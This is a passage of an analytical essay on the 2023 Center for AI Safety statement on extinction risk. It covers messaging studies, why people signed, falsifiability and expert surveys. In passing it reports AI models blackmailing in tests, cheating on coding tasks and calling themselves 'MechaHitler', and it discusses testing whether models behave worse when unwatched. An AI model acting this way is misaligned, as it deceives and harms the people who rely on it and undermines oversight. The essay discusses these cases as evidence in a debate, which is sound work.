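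Meyer had a different worry, that the sentence would direct public attention away from immediate harms such as propaganda and bias. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested this in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The University of Zurich reported that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained just as aware of its present harms. That is reassuring about readers, but it doesn't show whether newspapers and parliaments will neglect those harms.

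Newer studies have tested which warnings make people want to act, and warnings of extinction have done badly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk was the least effective theme. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect a story about all of humanity to their own lives. Lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health are easier to picture.

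A larger British trial pointed the same way in March 2026. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, gives the main results. On the trial's index of willingness, environmental damage scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14, the lowest of all. These are positions on an index, so 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial recorded action as well as stated willingness.

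In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Andrew Ng cited a large study by a British group, apparently this trial, as finding that extinction warnings had "largely failed". He wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction but was concerned about organizations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI. He had some grounds for concern, since Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, had promised evidence on messaging that AI safety campaigners could use immediately.

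But the trial measured what moves people to act, which is a poor guide to how dangerous something is. Someone may rightly fear a catastrophe and still see nothing useful to do about it. The missing mechanism also does not easily explain extinction's low score, because the participants had been reading about the subject. A longer statement in 2023 might have informed people better and still led very few of them to protest.

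### Attention and understanding

The sentence made headlines in many countries, and a prime minister quoted it from a podium, but that attention doesn't show that people understood the warning. Someone who understood it could describe at least one way AI might lead to extinction and say which step seemed most doubtful. Nobody can learn that from the sentence alone, and a poll that counts agreement doesn't test whether people know it.

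*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers some evidence of what happens when people get more than a bare warning. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk that included a two-sided conversation about the risk. The median estimate of the probability of existential risk, if people developed advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50 percent to 70 percent. Estimates moved most among those who had known least about the subject, as one would expect if the talk had given them something new. By the end, 96 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. However, people who go to a talk on existential risk are not typical, as their starting estimate of 50 percent shows, and they may have followed the speaker's confidence more than the argument. The survey also had no comparison group that heard only a one-sentence warning.

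The other comes from focus groups that Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026. Participants turned dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a July script that argued people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. The 2023 statement works in much the same way, giving names but no reasons. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the names with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and the new script was much more persuasive. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

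Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the comparison is imperfect, and focus groups are a poor basis for claims about a whole country. Still, the comparison suggests that a list of famous names persuades mainly people who already trust them, while a real event can reach others. But an event doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction either. After hearing about Hugging Face, participants took the danger more seriously, but some drew on films to imagine the rest. They brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps because the script had mentioned Hollywood.

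The July groups also supported all six policies that Engagious put to them, including government testing and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners may not need to convince people of the extinction risk to win support for some of the remedies that Hendrycks left out of the statement.

In November 2026 CAIS led a statement about Anthropic, released the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* has three sentences and 69 words, about three times as many as the 2023 statement, and is far more specific. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company itself warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. Going by what Hendrycks said in 2023, such details should have narrowed the coalition. Yet the signers at launch ranged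 from Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent voice on extinction risk, to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Laurence Tribe and McKibben signed both statements. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Hendrycks as saying that the members of this coalition "disagree on almost everything", and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signers within a week. The launch list did not include the heads of the leading AI companies, whose signatures had given the 2023 statement much of its news value. The later signers also had to agree on less about AI itself, since someone who thinks extinction is nonsense can still object to one company amassing power. The statement mentions AI that escapes human control, but it gives no more of a mechanism for extinction than the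 2023 statement did.

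## What does a signature on so general a sentence show?

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and longtime writer on computer security, signed the 2023 statement. Two days after it came out, he wrote in a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023), that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He blamed the discrepancy on his own reading of the sentence.

When he read the sentence, he concentrated on the comparison. He put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket" and thought that the world could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics. Earlier that spring, at a large security conference, he had argued that humanity was becoming too powerful for its systems of government, and had named AI, synthetic biology and nuclear weapons among the technologies that could have catastrophic consequences for society. The headlines about extinction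 surprised him. He concluded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

People who knew his books had less reason to be surprised. In *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018) he had written that fear of AI was more a reflection of our own society than a sign of the future. He does worry about AI and robots that act on the physical world, partly because of "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker into every machine of the same kind.

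The sentence presupposes that AI could cause extinction. Schneier rejects that possibility, rather than just considering it unlikely, so by his own account he signed something he didn't believe. But he takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, which fits the preamble, where the Center for AI Safety referred to "some of advanced AI's most severe risks".

His case shows that a careful reader could sign the sentence without believing in the risk of extinction, but not that many others did. If half of the signers in his position would publish a correction, a single correction suggests about two such signers. If only one in twenty would, it suggests about twenty. The larger figure isn't absurd, because few people like to admit publicly that they misread a 22-word sentence. There is little doubt about what Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio meant, because both have described their fears at length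 elsewhere.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) guessed that most of the other signers expected runaway AI to be some way off and to need a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. If so, they argued, the harm AI was already doing deserved more weight. Schneier agreed with them. They may have been right about the signers, but the sentence gives no date for runaway AI, so they couldn't have learned this from the signatures.

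### Is the sentence trivial?

Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher who studies online learning, had a simpler complaint, that reducing the risk of extinction from *anything* should be a global priority. He asked whether we had learned nothing from Oumuamua, the object from outside the solar system that passed about 24 million kilometres from Earth in October 2017, several days before astronomers noticed it. If Downes is right, we learn nothing about people from their signing the sentence, just as we would learn nothing from their signing a declaration that children should be safe.

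His principle makes sense only for things that could really cause extinction, as a large enough asteroid could. The sentence about AI follows from it only if AI is one of those things, and people disagreed about that. Yann LeCun dismissed such warnings as "AI doomism". About a quarter of the Americans in the Rethink Priorities poll disagreed with the sentence, which would be unusual if it were a platitude.

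The recommendation is therefore close to trivial, but it rests on a presupposition that isn't. This makes the signatures difficult to use as evidence, because readers easily pass over a presupposition, as Schneier did.

The economist Garett Jones noticed another way the sentence commits people to very little. He pointed out that halving a small risk counts as mitigating it, and that pandemics and nuclear wars cover a wide range of outcomes. Jones admired the sentence and saw in it "just the right dose of Straussianism", after the philosopher Leo Strauss, who thought that great writers of the past had hidden meanings for attentive readers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement, quoted Jones's comments in *AI #14* (2023).

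Mowshowitz replied that the word "extinction" was "not at all ambiguous about outcomes". He accepted that the risk might be very small, but thought this was the point, since even a small risk can be worth reducing.

Mowshowitz was right about the literal meaning of "extinction", but Jones better understood how people would read the sentence, since Schneier had signed it because of the comparison. Mowshowitz also quoted the researcher Daniel Eth, who joked that people who are told often enough that they don't mean literal extinction will eventually insist that they do, but Schneier insisted that he didn't mean it literally.

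### What did it cost to sign?

The technology writer Daniel Jeffries objected that signing requires little of the signer. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Guillaume Verdon, posting as Beff Jezos, called the petition part of a status game that tends towards "pure signal no substance".

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence explained how a degree can impress employers even if the student learned nothing useful. The degree works as a signal if studying is harder for less able people, so that they don't find it worthwhile to get one just to look able. Signing the 2023 statement took everyone about a minute, so by the same reasoning a signature is informative only if people who weren't worried had more to lose by signing than people who were.

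Many of the signers probably did have more to lose. A professor who thought the danger absurd would have had to endorse a claim they believed was false, and if David Krueger was right about the taboo, their colleagues might have laughed at them. Professors also had little to gain. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, counted more than 250 university professors among the signers and pointed out that they had no reason to hype a company's products.

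In September 2025, campaigners published the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI. Its organizers wrote about losing meaningful human control rather than extinction, because they believed that most heads of state and organizations would refuse to sign a text built around extinction. People who signed the 2023 statement accepted a word that others avoid, which is some evidence that they meant it.

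On the other hand, CAIS had made signing easier by approaching famous experts first. Once a Turing Award winner has signed, the next professor risks much less ridicule and may even like being listed alongside the winner. The 350 signatures were therefore not independent opinions, and the later ones are weaker evidence than the early ones.

### Can one sentence stand for several beliefs?

Even signers who read the sentence carefully and meant it could disagree about how likely extinction was and how it would happen. George McGowan, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, suspected that the sentence was the strongest one that all the important signers would accept, which would mean that its strength depended on the least worried of them.

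Suppose CAIS needs the signatures of five particular people, who put the chance of extinction at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent. The sentence has to be acceptable to the person at 0.1 percent. Someone who sees the five names learns a little about the lowest estimate and almost nothing about the highest. If one of the five reads the sentence as Schneier did, the lowest estimate may even be zero.

People still used the list of signatories to settle arguments. On 2 June 2023 Lakshya Jain, an election analyst, posted that the idea that AI was "likely to cause our extinction" generally came from people who had never engineered any AI. Alyssa Vance replied that the long list of company leaders, founders of the field and researchers showed this was false. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #15*, agreed with Vance and thought the sentence existed to refute exactly the claim Jain had made.

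Vance was only partly right. Some insiders, such as Hinton, fear extinction, which is enough to refute the claim that only outsiders do. But Jain had written about people who think extinction *likely*. An engineer who puts the chance at one in a thousand could sign the sentence and still agree with Jain that extinction is unlikely.

The list also can't show how common the fear is among engineers, since it leaves out everyone who didn't sign. Christopher Manning of Stanford's AI laboratory thought most people in AI were in a "quiet middle" that saw serious risks but expected careful engineering and regulation to deal with them, as had happened with electricity, cars and planes. He may well be right, but he was guessing about people who had kept quiet, as Lazar and colleagues were about the signatories.

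### An example with invented numbers

One can calculate how much a signature reveals using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose CAIS asks 1,000 people to sign, of whom 300 fear that AI could cause extinction, 400 fear only a lesser catastrophe, and 300 fear neither.

People who fear extinction sign with probability 0.9. People who fear only a lesser catastrophe sign with probability 0.6, because they like the general message or because, like Schneier, they read it as a comparison. People who fear neither sign with probability 0.05, perhaps to please a colleague. The probability that a signer fears extinction is then:

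P(fears extinction | signs) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.525 ≈ 51%

Now suppose CAIS offers the same people a more specific sentence, such as "There is at least a 1 percent chance that AI will kill every human being this century." People who fear extinction now sign with probability 0.6, because some of them dislike the number. The probability falls to 0.05 for people who fear a lesser catastrophe and to 0.01 for people who fear neither.

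| | People asked | Sign the general sentence | Sign the sharper sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear extinction | 300 | 270 (51% of signers) | 180 (89%) |
| Fear only a lesser catastrophe | 400 | 240 (46%) | 20 (10%) |
| Fear neither | 300 | 15 (3%) | 3 (1%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 525 | 203 |

A given person has a 30 percent chance of fearing neither extinction nor a lesser catastrophe. Among people who sign the general sentence, that chance is only 3 percent, so a signature is good evidence that someone fears at least one of the two. It is much weaker evidence that they fear extinction, because people who fear extinction are only one and a half times as likely to sign as people who fear a lesser catastrophe. With the sharper sentence, they are twelve times as likely to sign, and nearly nine in ten signers fear extinction. But the share of people who sign falls from about 53 percent to 20 percent,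 so CAIS loses more than half of its names.

The critics' objections imply different guesses about these probabilities. If the sentence is as trivial as Downes thought, every group signs at the same rate, and the signers are no more worried than the people who were asked. If Jeffries is right that signing is easy, more of the unworried will sign. At a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.05, they would make up 15 percent of the signers. But if Mowshowitz is right that nobody can mistake the meaning of "extinction", most people who fear only a lesser catastrophe will decline. If they sign at a rate of 0.2 instead of 0.6, 74 percent of signers fear extinction.

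The result also depends on who is asked to sign. Suppose that 5 percent of the people asked fear extinction, 65 percent fear a lesser catastrophe and 30 percent fear neither. At the original signing rates, only one signer in ten would fear extinction. The real list doesn't show how many people CAIS approached or how many refused, so the first 350 names could have come from 700 requests or from 7,000. The list also left out some signers, because CAIS published only names it considered prominent enough. Mowshowitz noted that he was one of those left out.

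In 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the 2023 statement as an attempt "to establish a consensus about risks from AI". The signatures show that hundreds of prominent people thought AI dangerous enough to deserve the world's attention, but they don't establish a consensus, even among the signers, that AI could cause extinction. A week after the statement came out, CJR, a magazine about journalism, more cautiously suggested that experts might not agree that AI threatened humanity's existence, but that reporters might have to get used to covering it as an existential question because experts were debating it. A list of serious people on one side of the debate is enough to support that conclusion.

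### Agreement without shared reasons

People can sign the same sentence for different reasons without being confused or dishonest. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that law and politics often work because people agree on a conclusion without agreeing on why it is right. One person may want to protect an endangered species because humans have duties to nature, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might one day yield a medicine. They can pass a law to protect it without resolving that argument. Those who would have lost the argument also keep their dignity, since nobody has officially declared their deepest beliefs mistaken.

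The philosopher Jacques Maritain told a similar story about the work that led to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. When someone was amazed that champions of violently opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights, the champions replied that they agreed about the rights "but on condition that no one asks us why".

The best defence of a statement with no mechanism is probably that people who fear different routes to extinction can all want governments to take AI more seriously, without first persuading each other. Even Schneier, who accepts none of those routes, wanted the world to put more effort into AI risk.

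But the people in these examples had agreed on something definite. A law to protect a species names the species, and the Universal Declaration has thirty articles. Sunstein was mainly defending agreement on particular results, such as who should win a court case. He knew that people also agree on broad principles, as constitution-makers do when they promise freedom of speech, but they then have to argue later over what those principles require. The 2023 signers left open both why AI was dangerous and what anyone should do about it.

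An agreement like this is valuable as long as people who sign it for different reasons would do roughly the same thing. Imagine three signers on a committee that advises a government. One fears engineered viruses, one fears loss of control, and one fears that a small group will use AI to seize power permanently. They would probably all vote for independent tests of new models and for a duty to report accidents. Then someone proposes moving all the most advanced AI into a single guarded government laboratory. The member who fears viruses likes this, because terrorists couldn't reach the models. The member who fears a seizure of power is appalled, because whoever ran the laboratory would have no rivals. The member who fears loss of control wants to know whether the laboratory would develop AI more slowly. Nobody could have seen this dispute from the sentence they all signed, and now they can't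 avoid it.

A version of this argument began within days of the statement. In *AI #15*, Mowshowitz quotes Yo Shavit, a researcher on AI policy, who told people worried about extinction to stop gloating over the headlines. Shavit wrote that getting attention was easy compared with building coalitions with people who disagreed with them. He suggested legal liability, audits and certification of models, reports on the largest training runs, and money for safety research. Many people who doubt that AI could cause extinction also support these measures, and Shavit thought they were worth having even if they achieved most, but not all, of what the worried people wanted.

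Mowshowitz also supported the measures, but asked whether they were most of what was needed or almost nothing. If only much stricter rules can prevent extinction, people could agree on audits, think they had succeeded, and still all die. A sceptic doesn't have this worry and may be content with audits. He and the sceptic can work together for a while, but they disagree about which measures would be enough.

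In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that comes closer to what Sunstein had in mind. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among them, along with religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed in 2023, didn't sign. Signers could fear unemployment, tyranny or extinction and still make the same demand, and a government would know what they wanted. But a signature on the 2025 statement is no better evidence that someone fears extinction than a signature from 2023, because people have so many other reasons to want a ban.

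### Would a survey have been better?

When CAIS announced the 2023 statement, some readers replied that the organization should have surveyed the signers instead. One suggested listing all the risks CAIS had described, marking each as actual or theoretical, and asking the signers to rate each one's probability. Another reader also wanted the signers to disclose any research money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, or from charities connected with the same movement. The request for disclosure seems fair, since critics had already asked what company heads stood to gain.

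A survey would have caught Schneier's misreading. If CAIS had asked him for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, he could hardly have overlooked the word "extinction", and he would presumably have answered zero or close to it.

A survey can also reveal a split that a list of names doesn't show. If 90 of 100 signers put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent and the other ten put it at 50 percent, the average would be about 5 percent, which none of them believes. The survey would therefore have to report the spread of answers as well as the average.

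The proposal has problems. "Actual or theoretical" is a poor question to ask about extinction, which remains theoretical until it happens. The risks also overlap, so adding up their probabilities would count some of the danger twice. For example, a race between companies might cause extinction by making loss of control more likely. Many signers also had no method for estimating probabilities. Krueger, for one, might have found it hard to give each route a percentage. Readers may also mistake a guess for a measurement if it is stated as a precise number.

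Fewer people would have taken part, too. Signing a sentence takes a minute, but thinking about the probability of each of several disasters takes much longer, and a company's lawyers would want to see its chief executive's answers first. People might answer an anonymous survey more freely, but a worried researcher couldn't have learned from it which colleagues were also worried, and showing that was much of the purpose of the list.

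A survey of the signers would also have reached only people willing to sign. Finding out what the whole field thinks requires asking a broad sample of researchers, as several expert surveys have done.

CAIS could have had most of the benefits of both. It was already emailing signers to verify their names, and could have added two optional questions to the form. One might have asked which routes to extinction the signer found believable: "misuse", "loss of control", "something else" or "none". The other might have asked whether the signer put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 1 percent, between 1 and 10 percent, or higher. CAIS could then have published the totals next to the list without revealing individual answers.

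CAIS would probably have lost few signatures by asking the questions, since anyone could have skipped them. Critics would no doubt have argued about the signers who left the questions blank. But if even 20 signers had ticked "none", CAIS would have known before the newspapers did that "extinction" was the wrong word for what some of its signers feared.

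## Can a claim of extinction risk be tested, and how large was the risk said to be?

Andrew Ng had helped found Google's deep-learning group and had taught machine learning to millions of people online. In June 2023, a week after the statement, he wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. But he respected Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed, and felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind". He promised to seek the explanation that the statement had left out by talking to people who might understand the danger, and to tell his readers what he learned.

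Ng answered in October in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter for the Halloween issue of his newsletter, The Batch. The people he asked had worried that someone would use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI would wipe out humans without meaning to, as humans have wiped out other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that refuting them was like proving a negative, and that he could no more prove that AI won't kill everyone than that radio waves from Earth won't lead space aliens to find us and wipe us out.

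Ng at least asked, which few critics did. But he didn't name the people he spoke to and summarized their answers in a single sentence, so readers can't tell whether the answers were vague or only his summary was. He also invests in AI companies, so he had something to lose if the fear spread. His comparison with aliens is a little unfair, because people build AI systems and can study how they behave, but nobody can examine aliens.

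Ng soon showed that a claim of extinction risk can be more specific than "it could happen". In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he recommended listing the steps that a catastrophe requires, estimating the probability of each and multiplying them. He applied this to an AI takeover in the next 100 years. A top AI system would have to adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000), other leading systems would have to fail to notice or stop it (less than 1 in 100), and it would have to obtain the means to kill everyone, such as nuclear weapons (less than 1 in 100). The product of these upper limits is 1 in 10 million per century, or about one extinction every billion years.

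He offered this to illustrate the method, and his figures are easy to dispute. Someone who put the three steps at 5, 50 and 10 percent would get 0.25 percent, which is 25,000 times Ng's result. They might argue that companies train their systems in similar ways, so a flaw in one is probably present in the others, and the second safeguard would fail just when people needed it. Ng could answer that argument, but he had no way to answer the claim that "it could happen".

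### Andreessen, Mechanize and the demand for a test

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wanted a test as well as an explanation. On 6 June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*). In it he asked the people who feared extinction, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone, and complained that the usual answer was that he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen. Andreessen was just as sure of the opposite view, that AI has no goals and won't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive, but he proposed no test for it.

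The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work, made the fullest version of the complaint two and a half years later in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They were responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's central claim is that present training methods give AI systems strange preferences of their own, and that a system more powerful than humanity would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

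The critics asked what the theory predicts about weaker systems that people can already observe. They agreed that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but argued that if the theory predicts nothing about these weaker systems, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares had written that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its real motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues replied that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might likewise be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

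Yudkowsky and Soares had offered evidence in an online appendix. Their examples included a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in tests, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a Grok chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares thought this behaviour looked alien, but Barnett and colleagues thought it looked thoroughly human, since people also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler. Each side took the same list as confirmation of its own theory. To use the list as a test, they would have had to agree in advance on which behaviour would count as alien.

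Defenders of the warning also reply that a prediction can only be tested against a rival prediction. Suppose two neighbours both expect the river to rise, but one expects it to flood the town and the other expects the levee to hold. A week of rain doesn't help to decide between them, and if one view can't be tested until the water reaches the levee, neither can the other. This is a fair point against people who expect very powerful AI and are sure it will be safe. It doesn't help defend a view that fits any evidence, such as the claim that the town may flood whether the river rises or falls. Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares now hold a view of this kind, since they always find new evidence compatible with what they believed before.

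In their essay, Barnett and colleagues accepted theoretical arguments about future systems, provided that some evidence supported the theory behind them. When the Effective Altruism Forum reposted the essay, one reader overstated this requirement, objecting that they accepted only empirical evidence.

### What "unfalsifiable" can mean

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a falsifiable claim. It is wrong if someone builds a superintelligence and people survive, though nobody should want to run that test. It is much harder to say what would prove the 2023 statement false.

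A critic can test only the assumption behind a recommendation, because no observation can contradict the recommendation itself, whether it is to reduce the risk from AI or to teach children to swim.

The statement presupposes that AI *could* cause extinction, and claims about what could happen are hard to refute. The philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, pointed out that evidence can confirm a bare claim that something exists but can't refute it. For example, no number of black ravens can refute the claim that white ravens exist, though one white raven would prove it. The claim that there is some route from AI to extinction has the same form. When somebody describes a route, however, others may be able to rule it out, as CERN's physicists did with the black holes.

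Giving a probability would have made the statement clearer, but only a little easier to test. A forecast of a 10 percent chance of rain may be good whether or not it rains that day. To check the forecaster, one collects 1,000 such days and sees whether it rained on about 100 of them. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* draws a contrast with John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday, a calculation anyone could repeat. There are no comparable records of civilizations that built advanced AI, so a probability of extinction can't be checked in the same way.

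A prediction of extinction also can't be confirmed, because nobody would be left to confirm it. People who fear extinction can only see their forecast fail or remain open, which makes it hard to bet on. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got round this by paying Yudkowsky $100 upfront. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. The bet will show that one of them was wrong about the date, but not who had the better estimate of the risk.

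### Why quiet years say little

Someone might still argue that humanity has survived for more than three years since the signers gave their warning in 2023. A simple calculation can show how much this should count against the warning.

If a claimed extinction risk of 10 percent is spread evenly over 30 years, the chance of surviving all 30 years is 0.9, and the chance of surviving the first three is 0.9^(3/30), or about 99 percent. That is only slightly lower than the 100 percent chance if there is no risk. A reader who began by thinking the two claims equally likely should therefore, after three years of survival, give the 10 percent claim a probability of 0.99 / (0.99 + 1), or 49.7 percent.

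Claims of a larger or more immediate risk do worse when nothing happens:

| Claimed risk of extinction | Chance of surviving the first three years if the claim is true | Probability of the claim after three quiet years, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% over 30 years | 99% | 49.7% |
| 10% over 10 years | 97% | 49.2% |
| 50% over 10 years | 81% | 44.8% |
| 70% over 3 years | 30% | 23.1% |

If the first of these risks stayed constant, a reader who thought the claim was 50 percent likely to be true would need to see about 626 years without extinction to lower that probability to 10 percent.

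Years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence against the risk because few people who fear AI think the risk is spread evenly over time. They expect it to come from systems that don't exist yet. The blogger titotal remarks in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trendline drawn through deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for current technology. That is a good answer to someone who is reassured because no catastrophe has happened so far. But the passing years don't support people who fear AI either, and a person could go on saying that the dangerous systems don't exist yet for a very long time.

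### Predictions that can fail along the way

A mechanism makes an extinction claim easier to test because most of its steps come before anyone dies. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction by a particular route at 10 percent, because they think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will reach some dangerous ability and a 20 percent chance that extinction follows if it does. Once the ability appears, their estimate should double to 20 percent. If tests show the ability is out of reach, the estimate should fall to zero. Either result is much stronger evidence than three years without a catastrophe.

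Ng suggested an early-warning signal of this kind in his Senate statement. He expected that before AI could help a poorly funded terrorist design a dangerous organism, it would help rich pharmaceutical companies create many new cures quickly and cheaply. If those cures haven't appeared, AI is probably not close to helping terrorists in this way. The signal could mislead, because a cure, unlike a weapon, must be safe and pass years of trials, but a biologist could examine that objection.

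The theory that AI systems only pretend to be friendly also predicts that a capable model will behave worse when it has reason to think nobody is watching. Researchers can test this by comparing how models behave when they have reason to think so and when they don't. The theory loses support if there is no difference across many models, provided the models can't recognize the tests, and gains some if the difference grows as models become more capable. Barnett and colleagues also made an implicit prediction when they wrote that language models had become dramatically more controllable through ordinary trial and correction. The break-in at Hugging Face the following summer counts against expecting that trend to continue smoothly, though it was far less serious than a plot to kill everyone.

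Naming mechanisms wouldn't make the general warning refutable, because if every described route failed its tests, someone could still say that there may be others. But a person who has seen ten routes fail has much less reason to fear an eleventh, and a government could reasonably move its money elsewhere. CAIS could have added a sentence saying which developments would make the signers more or less worried. Andreessen's question about the danger zone was a good one, and the 2023 statement contained nothing that would help answer it.

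### The numbers of 2022 and 2023

The largest survey asking AI researchers how big the risk is took place a few months after the 2023 statement appeared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research. Different respondents received different versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

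| Cause named in the question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most respondents (68 percent) also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, which is compatible with seeing a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

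The question also covered outcomes other than extinction. A researcher who feared that machines would rule over eight billion living people could give the same answer as one who feared that everyone would die, so readers cannot use this table to supply the risk estimate missing from the 2023 statement.

In the second row, the median for extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is one way for AI advances to cause extinction and so can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. No individual contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine, as mentioning an invasion of Poland did for the forecasters Tversky and Kahneman questioned in 1982.

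Wording had even larger effects on other forecasts and estimates. Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would outperform people at every task and another when machines could take over every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, but the forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. People gave far lower estimates after seeing the odds of some other rare events.

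Only 15 percent of the people invited took part. In the extreme case that nobody who ignored the invitation would have answered 10 percent or more, the share giving that answer among everyone invited would be 6 to 8 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had declined to take part because of how the organizers framed the questions. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, replied in its *FAQ* that it had looked up demographic details of many people who didn't respond, to check how representative the sample was. That is useful, but people of the same age, sex and country can still disagree about extinction. When other researchers asked AI scientists what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named existential risks.

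The other large source of estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the 169 participants were experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in predicting near-term events. They debated for months, and the organizers paid them to persuade one another. The question about AI was closer to the wording of the 2023 statement than Grace's was, though the organizers counted any fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Few people in either group changed their minds.

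Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with results on 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The superforecasters' lower forecast on this question does not show that they also underestimated the risk of extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants who forecast well in the short run did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. The next set of answers is due in 2030.

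The researchers in Grace's survey were also too cautious. They gave a 50% chance that AI could solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one with a Millennium Prize, within 27 years. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem three years later. This is a reason to discount the researchers' forecasts of AI progress, and perhaps to raise any estimate of risk that assumed slow progress. It isn't direct evidence of whether people can control the resulting AI.

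### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

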